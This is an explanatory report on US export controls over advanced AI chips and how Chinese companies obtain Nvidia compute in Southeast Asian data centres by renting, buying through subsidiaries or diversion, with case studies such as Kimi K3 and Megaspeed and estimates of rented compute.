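# US chip controls on Southeast Asian data-centre hubs: do they slow Chinese AI or backfire?

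## The chips, the host countries and the dispute

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of its most advanced artificial-intelligence chips to Chinese buyers. Chinese companies could still use such chips by paying to run their programs, over a network, on chips in a third country's data centres. Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia became the four hub states of this trade. On 19 November 2026 a US rule took effect that requires a licence to ship advanced chips to the hub states. It also requires a licence to use such chips, wherever they are, to supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Some expect the rule to slow Chinese AI, while others expect it to backfire by pushing Southeast Asia towards Chinese chips and cloud services.

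The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a part of the US Commerce Department, administers these controls.

### Training, inference and distance

Compute is the capacity to do the calculations that train and run AI models. Specialised chips supply most of it, and the American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones.

A new AI model produces meaningless output until it is trained. During training, developers feed it large quantities of data while an algorithm evaluates its outputs and adjusts its weights, the numbers that set how much each internal calculation counts. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which describes this process to justify controlling it, treats the trained weights as the valuable part because the design and code around them are often public or fairly easy to reconstruct.

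Training takes many chips because a large modern model requires roughly 10^26 operations. An H100, the 2022 Nvidia chip that others are usually compared with, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. One chip would need more than three thousand years. Ten thousand chips would need about four months at that peak rate, but real training runs reach perhaps 40% of the peak, so the job would take closer to ten months.

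To train a large model together, ten thousand chips also need fast connections to one another. Each chip works on a slice of the data or of the model, and the chips must repeatedly pool their corrections to the weights throughout the run, so the connections matter almost as much as the chips' speed. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) invited comments on a control based on this fact, which would exempt products that link up to, say, 256 AI chips to one another but exchange no more than a gigabyte a second with anything outside. A buyer could train small and medium models on one such product but would struggle to connect many of these products to train a large model.

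Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. Each request occupies a few chips for a few seconds and does not depend on the next, so an operator can spread inference over many sites. But the line between training and inference has blurred, because developers now improve a model by having it produce many attempts at a problem, which is inference, and training it on the good ones. *The H20 Problem*, a paper from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that favours tight controls, describes inference as central to training and to improving models already in use. Its complaint concerned the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market that was slower than the banned H100 on paper but 20% faster at inference. A control that covers only training in the narrow sense will therefore miss some of the computing that improves models.

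Users lose little by being far from the chips. A developer in Beijing can send its data to a centre near Singapore, start the training job and download the weights at the end. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights takes up two terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second link can transfer in under half an hour. The training data may be bulkier, but the heaviest traffic comes from the chips constantly sharing corrections to the weights, and it never leaves the site. During inference, the distance adds a few hundredths of a second to a reply that may take several seconds to generate. A tenant still has to consider how close the chips are to one another, what the electricity costs and whose law applies.

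### Measuring compute

Export rules need a number for how powerful a chip is. BIS uses total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions a second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which the industry counts as two operations, so the formula includes a 2. The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies.

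For the H100, Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second, a figure that relies on a shortcut for skipping zeros. BIS counts performance without the shortcut, which halves the number to 989.5 trillion operations, or 494.75 trillion multiply-accumulates. So:

TPP = 2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832

At 8 bits the chip performs twice as many operations on numbers half as long, so its TPP is the same. Under the 2023 definitions, a data-centre chip falls under the strictest control if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and it has at least 5.92 points of TPP per square millimetre of processor. An H100's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold and nearly ten times the 1,600 threshold, which fits IFP's statement that the chip exceeds the threshold almost tenfold.

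The TPP of a group of chips is the sum of their individual TPPs, so a regulator can set a limit for a whole data centre, as the November 2026 rule does. A thousand H100s, for example, have a TPP of 15.8 million.

Researchers usually estimate a company's or country's compute in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same amount. Measured by TPP, a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. The unit can also be a newer, faster chip such as Nvidia's B300, which gives a smaller count for the same compute. These conversions are rough. The H200 has the same processor and TPP as the H100, but its larger, faster memory makes it better at inference. Newer chips get much of their speed from calculating with very short numbers, which suit only some work. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* put the American lead over China in AI compute produced in 2026 at 21 to 49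 times, assuming no exports and no smuggling. The whole range comes from the choice between 4-bit and 8-bit figures for Nvidia's latest generation. Two estimates in H100-equivalents can therefore differ by a factor of two even when they are based on the same number of chips.

### Why Southeast Asia

Wen (2026), in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test*, writes that American and Chinese technology companies pledged billions of dollars to the region for its land, its electricity and a foothold in fast-growing digital markets. They were also drawn by governments that professed neutrality and were eager to do business with both Washington and Beijing. Singapore attracted data centres first because it had undersea cables and a concentration of corporate customers. It then held back new centres from 2019 to 2022 to save land and power, and much of the building moved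 across the strait to Johor in Malaysia. One company may own a centre's building and power supply, another may own the chips inside, and a third may sell access to them as a cloud service. American cloud companies own centres in the region, as do local groups such as Malaysia's YTL and companies with Chinese origins such as DayOne, which began as the international arm of the Chinese operator GDS. The tenants include American, local and Chinese firms, which rent either space for their own machines or time on someone else's. To find out which company is using a given chip, a regulator may have to ask the building's owner, the chip's owner, the cloud provider and the tenant.

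### The rules before November 2026

The October 2022 controls covered exports of advanced chips to China and Macau. They combined a speed threshold with a limit on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, and Nvidia lawfully designed products for China that stayed under the second limit. According to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that published a guide to the rules, BIS concluded that these products offered nearly the same training capability, and in October 2023 it dropped the data-exchange limit and redrew the thresholds around TPP. It also extended the licence requirement to 43 more countries, mostly in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia, but not to the hub states.

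A second change in the 2023 revision matters more for Southeast Asia. From 17 November 2023, sellers needed a licence to supply controlled chips anywhere in the world to a company if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS had never before used a customer's headquarters in this way to prevent circumvention. It said it was worried that Chinese companies would set up servers in other countries and continue training AI models there. CSET expected BIS to judge these licence applications case by case when the chips were going to a country like Germany, but by January 2026 BIS described its policy on such applications as a presumption of denial.

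The AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025 in the last days of the Biden administration, would have required a licence to export advanced chips to any buyer in any country. The law firm Miller & Chevalier describes three tiers of countries, with a buyer's treatment depending on its country's tier. BIS justified the rule partly by citing credible reporting that Chinese companies had bought restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries in places without controls. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Industry and allied governments protested, and that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It never enforced the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally rescinds it.

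The next move loosened the controls on China itself. According to Pillsbury, another law firm, it began on 8 December 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. For chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, it replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review under strict conditions. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to American customers, a laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and the buyer must screen its own remote users. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) calculates that the policy changes then under consideration could shrink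 the performance gap created by the controls from 23.6 times to 3.54 times.

Side by side, the rules in force in early 2026 treated the same chips very differently:

| Transaction | US licence |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's newest chips to a company in China | Required; BIS presumes denial |
| H200s to a company in China | Required; BIS decides case by case |
| Either chip to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia | Required; BIS presumes denial |
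| Either chip to a Malaysian operator, with no Chinese party to the sale | Not required |
| A Chinese company's rental of either chip from that operator | Not required, on the usual reading |

Export controls leave a gap for rented computing because they apply to goods, software and technology that cross a border or change hands. When a Malaysian operator bought H100s, the chips were exported from the United States to Malaysia and stayed there. A Chinese tenant who later ran a training job on them received only the results of the calculations. The Chinese company owned none of the hardware and depended on the operator, but it could rent chips that BIS would not have let it buy in China.

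This renting was publicly known. In 2023, BIS asked cloud providers how they might recognise a customer who was developing a large model, and what further rules were needed. CSET pointed out in its guide that Chinese companies could still rent advanced chips from cloud providers based outside China, including American ones, and predicted that BIS would deal with this within about a year, but it took three. BIS now presents the control on remote access as a "logical extension of existing controls" (*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). It is still unsettled whether all the earlier renting was lawful. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, describes as contestable the assertions BIS makes in the new rule about past deployments with Chinese remote users.

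### Two causal chains

When BIS (2026) announced the November rule, it said the rule was meant to stop Chinese companies from getting round the chip controls through data centres in third countries, and to promote the adoption of American technology around the world. The dispute is over whether the rule serves the first aim and whether it hinders the second in the process.

The case for the rule rests on four claims, and it needs all of them:

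1. Chinese developers do a substantial part of their training on US chips in the hub states.
2. The licences really take that compute away, which means that operators can tell who their customers are and that BIS can catch the ones who look the other way.
3. The developers cannot replace what they lose, soon and at a bearable price, with Chinese chips, licensed H200s or data centres in other countries.
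4. With less compute they produce weaker models, or produce them later.

IFP estimates that Chinese factories are so constrained that even the peak output of Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will fall well short of domestic demand. If that is right, China cannot fully replace the US chips it loses, so each one denied to a Chinese company reduces China's total supply. But the same reasoning makes the January 2026 policy awkward for the rule's defenders, because a developer shut out of Johor may be able to apply for H200s in Shanghai. BIS relies most on the claim that fewer chips lead to weaker models, but it argues for that claim least. Its 2025 rule attributes progress in AI partly to dramatic increases in computing power and training data, which leaves open the possibility that developers can also make progress by getting more out of the chips they have.

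The backfire argument has its own requirements:

1. The licences impose real costs on the hub states: delayed or refused chips, departing tenants, cancelled buildings.
2. Governments and customers there react by buying Chinese, when they could also comply, wait, or rent from American cloud companies, which do not need the new licence to ship chips to the hub states.
3. Chinese suppliers have enough good chips to spare for export.
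4. The switch lasts, and it costs Washington influence, because the United States cannot attach conditions to chips it does not control.

People have raised this worry since the controls began. A member of Congress commenting on the 2022 rules passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace those of American suppliers. BIS replied in 2023 that it shared the concern about unilateral controls that put US companies at a disadvantage, and that it intended to keep the rules as focused as possible. BIS did not say in its reply how large the effect might be.

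Both arguments depend on how many chips Huawei can make. If Huawei cannot meet demand in China, Chinese developers will miss the compute they rented abroad, which strengthens the case for the rule, and Huawei will have few chips to sell in Kuala Lumpur or Jakarta, which weakens the case that the rule backfires. A rapid rise in Huawei's production would have the opposite effects. Even if chips are scarce, Beijing could send some abroad to gain influence, which would leave fewer for Chinese developers. The quality of the chips also matters. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* finds that Nvidia's lead over other vendors is narrowing, though not by enough to compel a major shift in the market. That finding applies to buyers who are free to choose, and a buyer waiting for a US licence may accept a weaker chip.

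Both arguments could be right, since the same rule can make Chinese developers lose a year of training and the United States lose customers in Southeast Asia for a decade. Both could also be wrong if Chinese tenants move to data centres in countries that the destination licence does not name and keep their volumes there low enough to avoid notice, while the hub states keep buying American chips under licence and have fewer tenants.

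## How Chinese companies obtain US computing power in Southeast Asia

A Chinese company can gain access to US chips in a hub state in three ways. It can rent them from a non-Chinese operator, have a subsidiary outside China buy them, or use diverted chips. All three may look the same in the data centre, for example as Nvidia machines in Johor running a job for a developer in Beijing. Until November 2026, their legality under US law depended on who had bought the machines, who controlled that buyer, and whether the machines had gone where the buyer said they would.

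| Route | Who buys the chips | Who holds them | Who uses them | US law before 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renting | A non-Chinese operator | The operator | A Chinese tenant, over a network | No licence needed, on the usual reading |
| Overseas subsidiary | The Chinese company's subsidiary | The subsidiary | The subsidiary or its parent | Licence needed since November 2023; BIS presumes denial |
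| Diversion | A buyer who names a permitted user or country | Someone else, often in China | Whoever receives the chips, or that party's tenants | Illegal without a licence |

Several of the reported cases are disputes about which row of this table they belong in.

### Renting from a non-Chinese operator

In November 2025, The Wall Street Journal traced one rental from the chip maker to the Chinese user. Nvidia sold Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, to Aivres, a server maker in California. Aivres sold 32 racks of servers, each holding 72 chips (2,304 in total), for about $100 million to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecoms company, which put them in a data centre in Jakarta. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, rented the servers. Its work there is training AI systems for financial and scientific uses, according to *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*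 (Tan, 2026), an article for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank.

On the usual reading of the rules, no company in this chain needed a US licence, because Nvidia sold to an American company, Aivres sold to an Indonesian one, and INF Tech received no hardware. If INF Tech had set up a subsidiary in Jakarta and ordered the same 32 racks, the seller would have needed a licence from BIS, which would probably have refused.

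The rules defined a Chinese company narrowly. According to the Journal, about a third of Aivres belongs to Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign parties that cannot receive US goods without a licence. Aivres still counted as an American company under the rules because a one-third shareholder is not a parent.

INF Tech said that it complied with US export controls and did no military research. The second claim had some legal significance, because BIS had warned in May 2025 that sellers might need a licence to supply chips to cloud providers in some cases. The warning applied only if the seller knew that the provider would use the chips to train models for a Chinese company and that the models would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. It did not cover renting for ordinary commercial work. But a seller in California has little means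 of knowing what a tenant in Shanghai will do with a model.

In an earlier report, from June 2025, the Journal described four engineers who flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with suitcases full of hard drives. The drives held spreadsheets, images and video for training a model. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre, where the engineers loaded the data and ran the training. They planned to take the results home. Training data can be so bulky that flying it is quicker than sending it over a network. At the usual eight chips per server, 300 servers would hold about 2,400 chips, close to the size of INF Tech's cluster. The Journal did not name the employer, so outsiders cannot check what it trained or how good the model was.

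Much larger companies do the same. The Financial Times reported in November 2025, citing people with direct knowledge, that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres. Alibaba is China's largest cloud company and develops the Qwen models; ByteDance owns TikTok and develops the Doubao models. According to the newspaper, they typically leased capacity in centres owned and run by non-Chinese companies, and training abroad had increased since April 2025, when Washington restricted sales of the H20 chip to China. This timing suggests that renting abroad partly replaced chips the companies had been buying at home. The newspaper reported that DeepSeek, which had stockpiled Nvidia chips before the bans, was an exception and trained in China. Chinese law restricts the export of personal data, so work that depends on Chinese customers' records has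 to stay in the country.

Tan writes that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have relied primarily on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their most advanced models. The claim is tentative because neither company publishes where it trains its models.

The company renting out the chips may also be American. Oracle, a US cloud company, reportedly rents Nvidia chips in Johor to ByteDance, which industry analysts have described as one of its main customers there. Washington can question an American operator, inspect its records and punish it under US law, which is much harder with a small Malaysian firm. ByteDance's reported use of Oracle also weakens the idea that Chinese companies rent abroad mainly to hide from the United States, since a company that wanted secrecy above all would be unlikely to choose Oracle.

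Tan thinks secrecy plays some part. Chinese companies could also lawfully rent chips in data centres inside the United States, and he expects that some do, though he finds much less information about it. He thinks they probably prefer third countries because US agencies have more legal and practical power to collect intelligence at home.

Tan writes that Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's new capacity on contracts of five to seven years. Operators can use these contracts to get bank loans to buy the chips, so Chinese demand helps determine how much gets built. Chinese companies also rent outside the hub states. According to Tan, the Chinese internet company Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Blackwell chips through a Japanese cloud provider. He also counts at least eleven Chinese entities with links to the state that have sought restricted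 US technology through cloud services in third countries.

Where BIS was already licensing chip sales, it could have stopped such rentals by making each licence conditional on the operator turning Chinese tenants away. Tan says that BIS did not use this power and suggests several reasons why Washington may have preferred to wait. Rentals earn money for American companies, they may show the US government what Chinese developers are doing, and the threat of ending them gives Washington leverage in negotiations as long as it has not been carried out. If Washington reasoned this way, the rentals of 2023 to 2026 were at least partly a policy choice. However, BIS could not have imposed this condition on sales to the hub states, because those sales did not need a licence.

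### The dispute over Kimi K3

In July 2026 the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters whose weights anyone can download. Moonshot said the model outperformed every rival except Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, publicly accused Moonshot of having "acquired GB300-equipped servers" and "accessed GB300s in Thailand", probably to train its models (Quartz, 2026). The GB300 combines Nvidia's B300 chips with a general-purpose processor.

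Kratsios did not name Kimi K3 in that sentence and qualified the training claim with "likely", though the statement is often retold as a claim that Moonshot trained K3 on GB300s in Thailand. He also made two allegations with different legal consequences. If Moonshot, a Chinese company, acquired the servers, whoever sold or transferred them needed a licence. If Moonshot only accessed them, it may have been a tenant like INF Tech. Tom's Hardware wrote at the time that buying Blackwell chips was illegal but renting them was apparently allowed.

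Moonshot and the Chinese embassy in Washington did not respond to requests for comment that day. Kratsios had also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, which here means training its model on the outputs of Anthropic's. China's Ministry of Commerce responded to that charge in a statement that CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. The ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation was common in both countries.

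Later reporting partly supports the claim about the chips. Three people familiar with the matter told The Information, an American technology publication, that Moonshot had trained K3 on Nvidia chips including Blackwells. Bloomberg reported a cluster of about 20,000 Nvidia chips and named Alibaba as the supplier. Asia Tech Review's *Alibaba, Moonshot and the US government squabble over what trained Kimi K3* reports conflicting accounts of which chips were used. People close to Moonshot said they were H200s. Alibaba denied this and confirmed only that it had rented some Nvidia capacity to Moonshot, while Kratsios said the chips were Blackwells. The newsletter tentatively places the cluster in Thailand. According to The Next Web, Alibaba did not deny the 20,000 figure and declined to say which chips it had supplied.

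Each party has a reason to prefer its own version. The H200 is the least awkward answer for Moonshot, because BIS has been willing since January 2026 to consider licences for H200s in China. Alibaba may not want to confirm any particular chip in any particular country. The White House was arguing for tougher treatment of Moonshot. The best evidence for Blackwells comes from the three people who spoke to The Information, but they are anonymous and may not have seen the contracts.

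Whether anyone broke the law depends on facts that none of these accounts settles:

| What Moonshot may have used | Legal position in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Blackwells in Thailand that a non-Chinese operator owned, with Alibaba renting them and letting them on to Moonshot | Lawful, on the usual reading |
| Blackwells in Thailand that a subsidiary of Alibaba or Moonshot had bought since November 2023 | The seller needed a licence, which BIS would presumably have refused |
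| H200s in China | Lawful if they came in under a licence |
| Blackwells in China | Almost certainly diverted |

Alibaba is one of Moonshot's largest investors and, The Next Web reports, expects the companies it backs to use its cloud. Whichever row is correct, a data-centre operator in Thailand might therefore have had a contract with Alibaba and no dealings with Moonshot. In that case, even an operator that checked its own customer carefully would not have identified the developer whose model was running on its chips.

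Moonshot's reported cluster suggests that Tan underestimates the smaller rentals. Tan considers INF Tech's 2,300 chips enough to fine-tune a leading model but orders of magnitude too few to train one. If Moonshot's cluster had 20,000 Blackwells, it would be about nine times the size of INF Tech's. If Moonshot's chips were H200s, INF Tech would have had more than a quarter of the compute that trained one of the strongest open models in the world, because each of its Blackwells has about two and a half times the TPP of an H200.

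In *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*, The Information reports that Moonshot has since dropped a plan to use Blackwells in an Indonesian data centre, in the week that BIS announced the November 2026 rule. Moonshot seems to have wanted to rent lawfully and stopped when the law changed. But Stan (2026), in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*, relays a Bloomberg report about a contract for 32 servers with B300 chips inside China, where the United States does not allow their sale. Moonshot disputes the documents. If they are genuine, Moonshot was renting there too, but somebody else had diverted the chips.

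### Buying through an overseas subsidiary

Some Chinese companies want to own their machines because ownership costs less over several years of heavy use and they need not worry that an operator will cancel the lease. The company registers a subsidiary in, say, Singapore or Malaysia. The subsidiary orders servers from a manufacturer or dealer, rents floor space and power in a data centre, and installs the machines. Engineers at the parent company then log in from China. The buyer, recipient and destination on the shipping papers are all in a hub state.

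This was generally lawful until November 2023, when BIS made the location of the parent's headquarters decisive.

For about a year, though, exporters could not be sure that this headquarters test still applied. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule moved the test for the most powerful class of chips from one part of the export regulations to another, where it became part of the new worldwide licence requirement. Four months later BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. Exporters could conclude either that BIS would now ignore the headquarters test too, or that the test still applied because it dated from 2023 and BIS had merely moved it. Morrison Foerster says that from May 2025 onwards it was unclear which elements of the Diffusion Rule that restated older guidance were still valid.

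BIS confirmed in guidance on 31 May 2026 that the headquarters test had applied throughout. Its promise not to enforce the Diffusion Rule covered only the new requirements based on destination, and only for sales that involved no company covered by the headquarters test. BIS added that genuine data-centre operators whose activities were consistent with the regulations did not have to stop using or servicing the chips they already had until further notice.

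The guidance meant that, on BIS's reading, the previous year's sales had also needed licences. US law allows civil penalties for an export violation without proof of intent, but a criminal conviction requires a wilful breach. A seller who had honestly misread the rules would therefore have a better defence against prosecution than against a fine. It is unclear whether a Chinese subsidiary that bought chips during that year counts as a genuine operator that may keep running them.

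The number of chips moved this way is not publicly known. ChinaTechNews's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that by July 2026 Trump administration officials had been examining whether firms had used a loophole to ship advanced chips to Chinese subsidiaries abroad. Kratsios's word "acquired" would fit such a purchase, but he did not say who bought the servers or when.

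The headquarters test works well for a subsidiary that carries its parent's name, but less well for companies with complicated histories. Many Chinese firms have opened offices in Singapore in recent years, partly to reduce their exposure to tension between Washington and Beijing, a practice some people call "Singapore-washing". A firm that has moved its real management there may no longer be headquartered in China, but changing only its listed address does not move its headquarters. A dealer filling an order has to use company registers and the buyer's own answers to determine whether the management has moved.

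### Diversion

Diversion begins with a sale that looks legal. A buyer tells the supplier that the servers are for a particular company in a particular country, but they go to someone else. They may end up in China or stay in Southeast Asia with a company that could not have bought them openly.

Singapore's best-known prosecution began in February 2025, when two Singaporeans and a Chinese citizen were charged with fraud for allegedly deceiving server suppliers about who the end users would be. The following week, the home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said the case involved about $390 million of equipment. He said the servers came from the American manufacturers Dell and Supermicro, might contain Nvidia chips, and had gone on to Malaysia, though he did not know whether that was their final destination.

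Prosecutors charged the men with lying to suppliers because breaking a BIS rule is not in itself a crime in Singapore, which has no duty to enforce another country's unilateral export controls. They must prove that the men made false statements to the sellers, but not where the chips are now. A conviction would therefore not prove that the chips reached China.

American prosecutors can charge people for the export itself. In a Florida indictment, the Justice Department accuses four people of illegally exporting Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand between September 2023 and November 2025.

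The Megaspeed case is much larger and less clear. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, began in 2015 as 7Road International. AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026), a Reuters report, gives this timeline. The company took its present name in March 2023 and became an official Nvidia cloud partner that November. In 2024 US authorities began investigating possible export violations. In June 2025 American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. Huang left in August 2025. On 23 November 2026, four days after the new rule took effect, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to the Entity List, along with its Thai and Malaysian subsidiaries, its owner Swiftdata, and Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba.

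The department's stated reason for the listing was a significant risk that the companies were "being or becoming involved" in diversion, a standard that a company can meet without having diverted any chips. Reuters reported after the listing that nobody had found Megaspeed in violation, and the company says that its business is legitimate and lawful. Singapore has been investigating Megaspeed and six people linked to it over possible false declarations in the purchase of servers. The investigation of the company began in February 2025 and was still open in late November. In October 2026, the press reported that Huang was suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. China denies that she is a spy, and Singapore says that it did not investigate her for espionage.

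The known payments look more like renting than smuggling. A person familiar with the arrangement told Reuters that Apex had paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance to rent computing capacity in Southeast Asia, and had taken some of their assets as security. Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, pledged its whole business, which had assets of about 8.8 billion ringgit (about $2 billion) at the end of 2024. The same person said such prepayments are common between data-centre companies and their customers. *Alibaba, Megaspeed's backer, co-founded a military-linked AI lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation into how Megaspeed ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba. Alibaba called the report groundless. It also says that the listing of Apex is an error, that Apex has never diverted restricted chips, and that it will challenge the decision.

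The relationship may be older than the controls. *Nvidia Introduced Alibaba to Alice Huang for Workaround on U.S. Export Controls*, another report by The Information, cites three people with direct knowledge who say Nvidia's sales staff made the introduction months before the first restrictions took effect in October 2022. If the plan was for a third party to buy chips abroad and rent them to Alibaba, the rules at the time allowed it, although the headline calls it a workaround.

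These facts are consistent with three accounts of Megaspeed. If it was an independent Singaporean operator and its chips stayed in its data centres, Alibaba was a tenant, though an unusually generous one. If Megaspeed had a Chinese parent, every sale to it after November 2023 needed a licence. Swiftdata's ownership matters here because Huang transferred Megaspeed to it in late 2023, around when the headquarters test took effect. If chips left the data centres for China, that was diversion, whoever owned Megaspeed.

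Alibaba's prepayment makes renting harder to distinguish from buying. A customer that pays billions in advance is financing the purchase of the chips. If it also holds a claim on the operator's entire business, it bears much of an owner's risk and may have some of an owner's influence. Before November 2026, the law nevertheless treated it as a customer as long as it did not control the operator. If Megaspeed had defaulted and Apex had taken the servers, the transfer would have needed a licence because Apex had a Chinese parent.

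### "Loophole" and "leak"

American politicians describe all of these arrangements in the same terms. When BIS announced the November rule, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, praised it for closing loopholes that China had exploited for years. In his statement, published by the committee as *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he added that the most advanced American chips are "simply not for sale" to China. Blackwell chips had not been for sale to China for a long time, but INF Tech could use them without buying any.

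Better enforcement would not have stopped the rental in Jakarta, because the law allowed it. An inspector would have found all 2,304 chips in the data centre, in the possession of the company that had declared them. Calling both renting and smuggling a leak is therefore misleading, because it suggests that better enforcement would stop both. Washington had to change the law to stop the rental, and has now done so. Under the change, operators must find out who their tenants are and, as the Kimi K3 affair suggests, who their tenants' tenants are.

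US rules already prohibited sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries, but for a year exporters were not certain that the prohibition applied. They still have no easy way to trace a buyer's ownership. Clear guidance, reliable company registers and penalties for sellers who do not check ownership would help prevent these sales, while a ban on renting computing power would add little.

Diverted chips are hard to find. Regulators need to compare what a buyer ordered with what is in the building, and they need help from governments whose own laws may not forbid the shipment. The destination licence lets BIS question a buyer before the chips leave, but it cannot show where they went afterwards. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said in November 2026 that his country did not want companies to use it to evade US controls. Earlier that month, AsiaOne reports, his government had complained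 that the FBI and the Justice Department were giving only "limited" help with its own investigation into AI chip deals, despite repeated requests.

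## How much Chinese AI training runs in the region

Nobody has published a measurement of how much Chinese AI training takes place in the hub states, but researchers have estimated how much compute Chinese companies rent there. Their figures suggest between 400,000 and 1.2 million H100-equivalents in 2026, or very roughly 15% to 25% of all the compute these companies can use. It is much less clear how much of this is used to train models rather than to answer chatbot requests or rank TikTok videos, and the evidence comes mostly from anonymous insiders who spoke to journalists.

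### The region's share of China's compute

IFP estimates that compute rented abroad makes up 23% of China's total in 2026 and could reach 32% by 2027. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, quotes these figures and adds that two-thirds of China's overseas rental demand is in Southeast Asia. She is an economist at the French bank Natixis. Multiplying the shares gives the part of China's compute that lies in the region:

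2026: 0.23 × 0.67 = 0.15

2027: 0.32 × 0.67 = 0.21

So about 15% of China's compute would be in Southeast Asia in 2026 and about 21% in 2027. The two-thirds share is the weaker input, because Garcia Herrero names no source for it. "Demand" could mean money, megawatts or chips, and the regional split may differ for each. Southeast Asia is also larger than the four hub states, though they have most of its big data centres. The 2026 result would be 12% if the true share were a half and 18% if it were four-fifths.

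The 2027 figure also depends on Southeast Asia keeping its share of a growing market and on Chinese companies being able to keep renting, which the November 2026 rule is meant to prevent.

Some writers give rented compute as a percentage increase over what a country has at home, which produces a larger number than its share of the total. If a country has 77 chips at home and rents 23 abroad, the rented chips are 23% of its total but add 30% to its domestic stock. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, suggests that renting could be raising China's compute by over 60%. A 60% increase corresponds to a share of about 38%, which is still well above IFP's figure, though by less than the 60% implies.

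### Counting the rented chips

A count of chips gives a higher share than IFP's. Aqib Zakaria's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in the first half of 2026 in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, adds up the chips that Chinese companies had bought legally, smuggled, made at home or rented. For the rented chips, Zakaria gave each known cluster a range of possible sizes and added a multiplier for undiscovered clusters. He then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the sum many times with values drawn at random from the ranges.

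The median estimate of the compute China rents abroad was 1.03 million H100-equivalents, with a range from 600,000 to 1.8 million. Zakaria calls this estimate "the mother of all uncertainties". He put the chips inside China at about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, so rented compute would be 36% of China's total. If two-thirds of the rented compute is in Southeast Asia, the region hosts about 680,000 H100-equivalents for China, or 24% of China's total.

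Much of the gap between 24% and 15% may come from timing. Zakaria left out pending H200 orders, while IFP's figure is for 2026, when China was adding chips at home. Erich Grunewald, a researcher who studies chip smuggling and export controls, forecast that China would acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, with a 90% interval from 150,000 to 600,000. A B300 does about two and a half times the work of an H100, so his central forecast equals about 800,000 H100s.

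Grunewald's forecast covers only chips that Chinese companies would own, not those they use remotely, so it adds to the total number of chips but not to the number rented. Adding it to Zakaria's count, and leaving the rented chips unchanged, lowers the rented share from 36% to 28% and the region's share to 19%. The lower shares assume that the forecast chips arrived. Grunewald expected about 60% of them to be legally imported H200s, whose import depended on decisions in both Washington and Beijing.

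The remaining difference could come from smuggling. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025 (the median estimate), with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Replacing Zakaria's figure of 452,000 with Epoch's median lowers the rented share by less than two percentage points, but using the top of Epoch's range lowers it to about 21%, slightly below IFP's figure.

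A ChinaTalk reader pointed to a government speech that offers a rough check on the number of chips inside China. In the speech, the government put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops by the end of 2025. An H100 performs about one petaflop (10^15 operations a second) at 16 bits. The total is therefore about 1.6 million H100-equivalents if officials counted at 16 bits, not far below Zakaria's 1.8 million, and half that if they counted at 8 bits.

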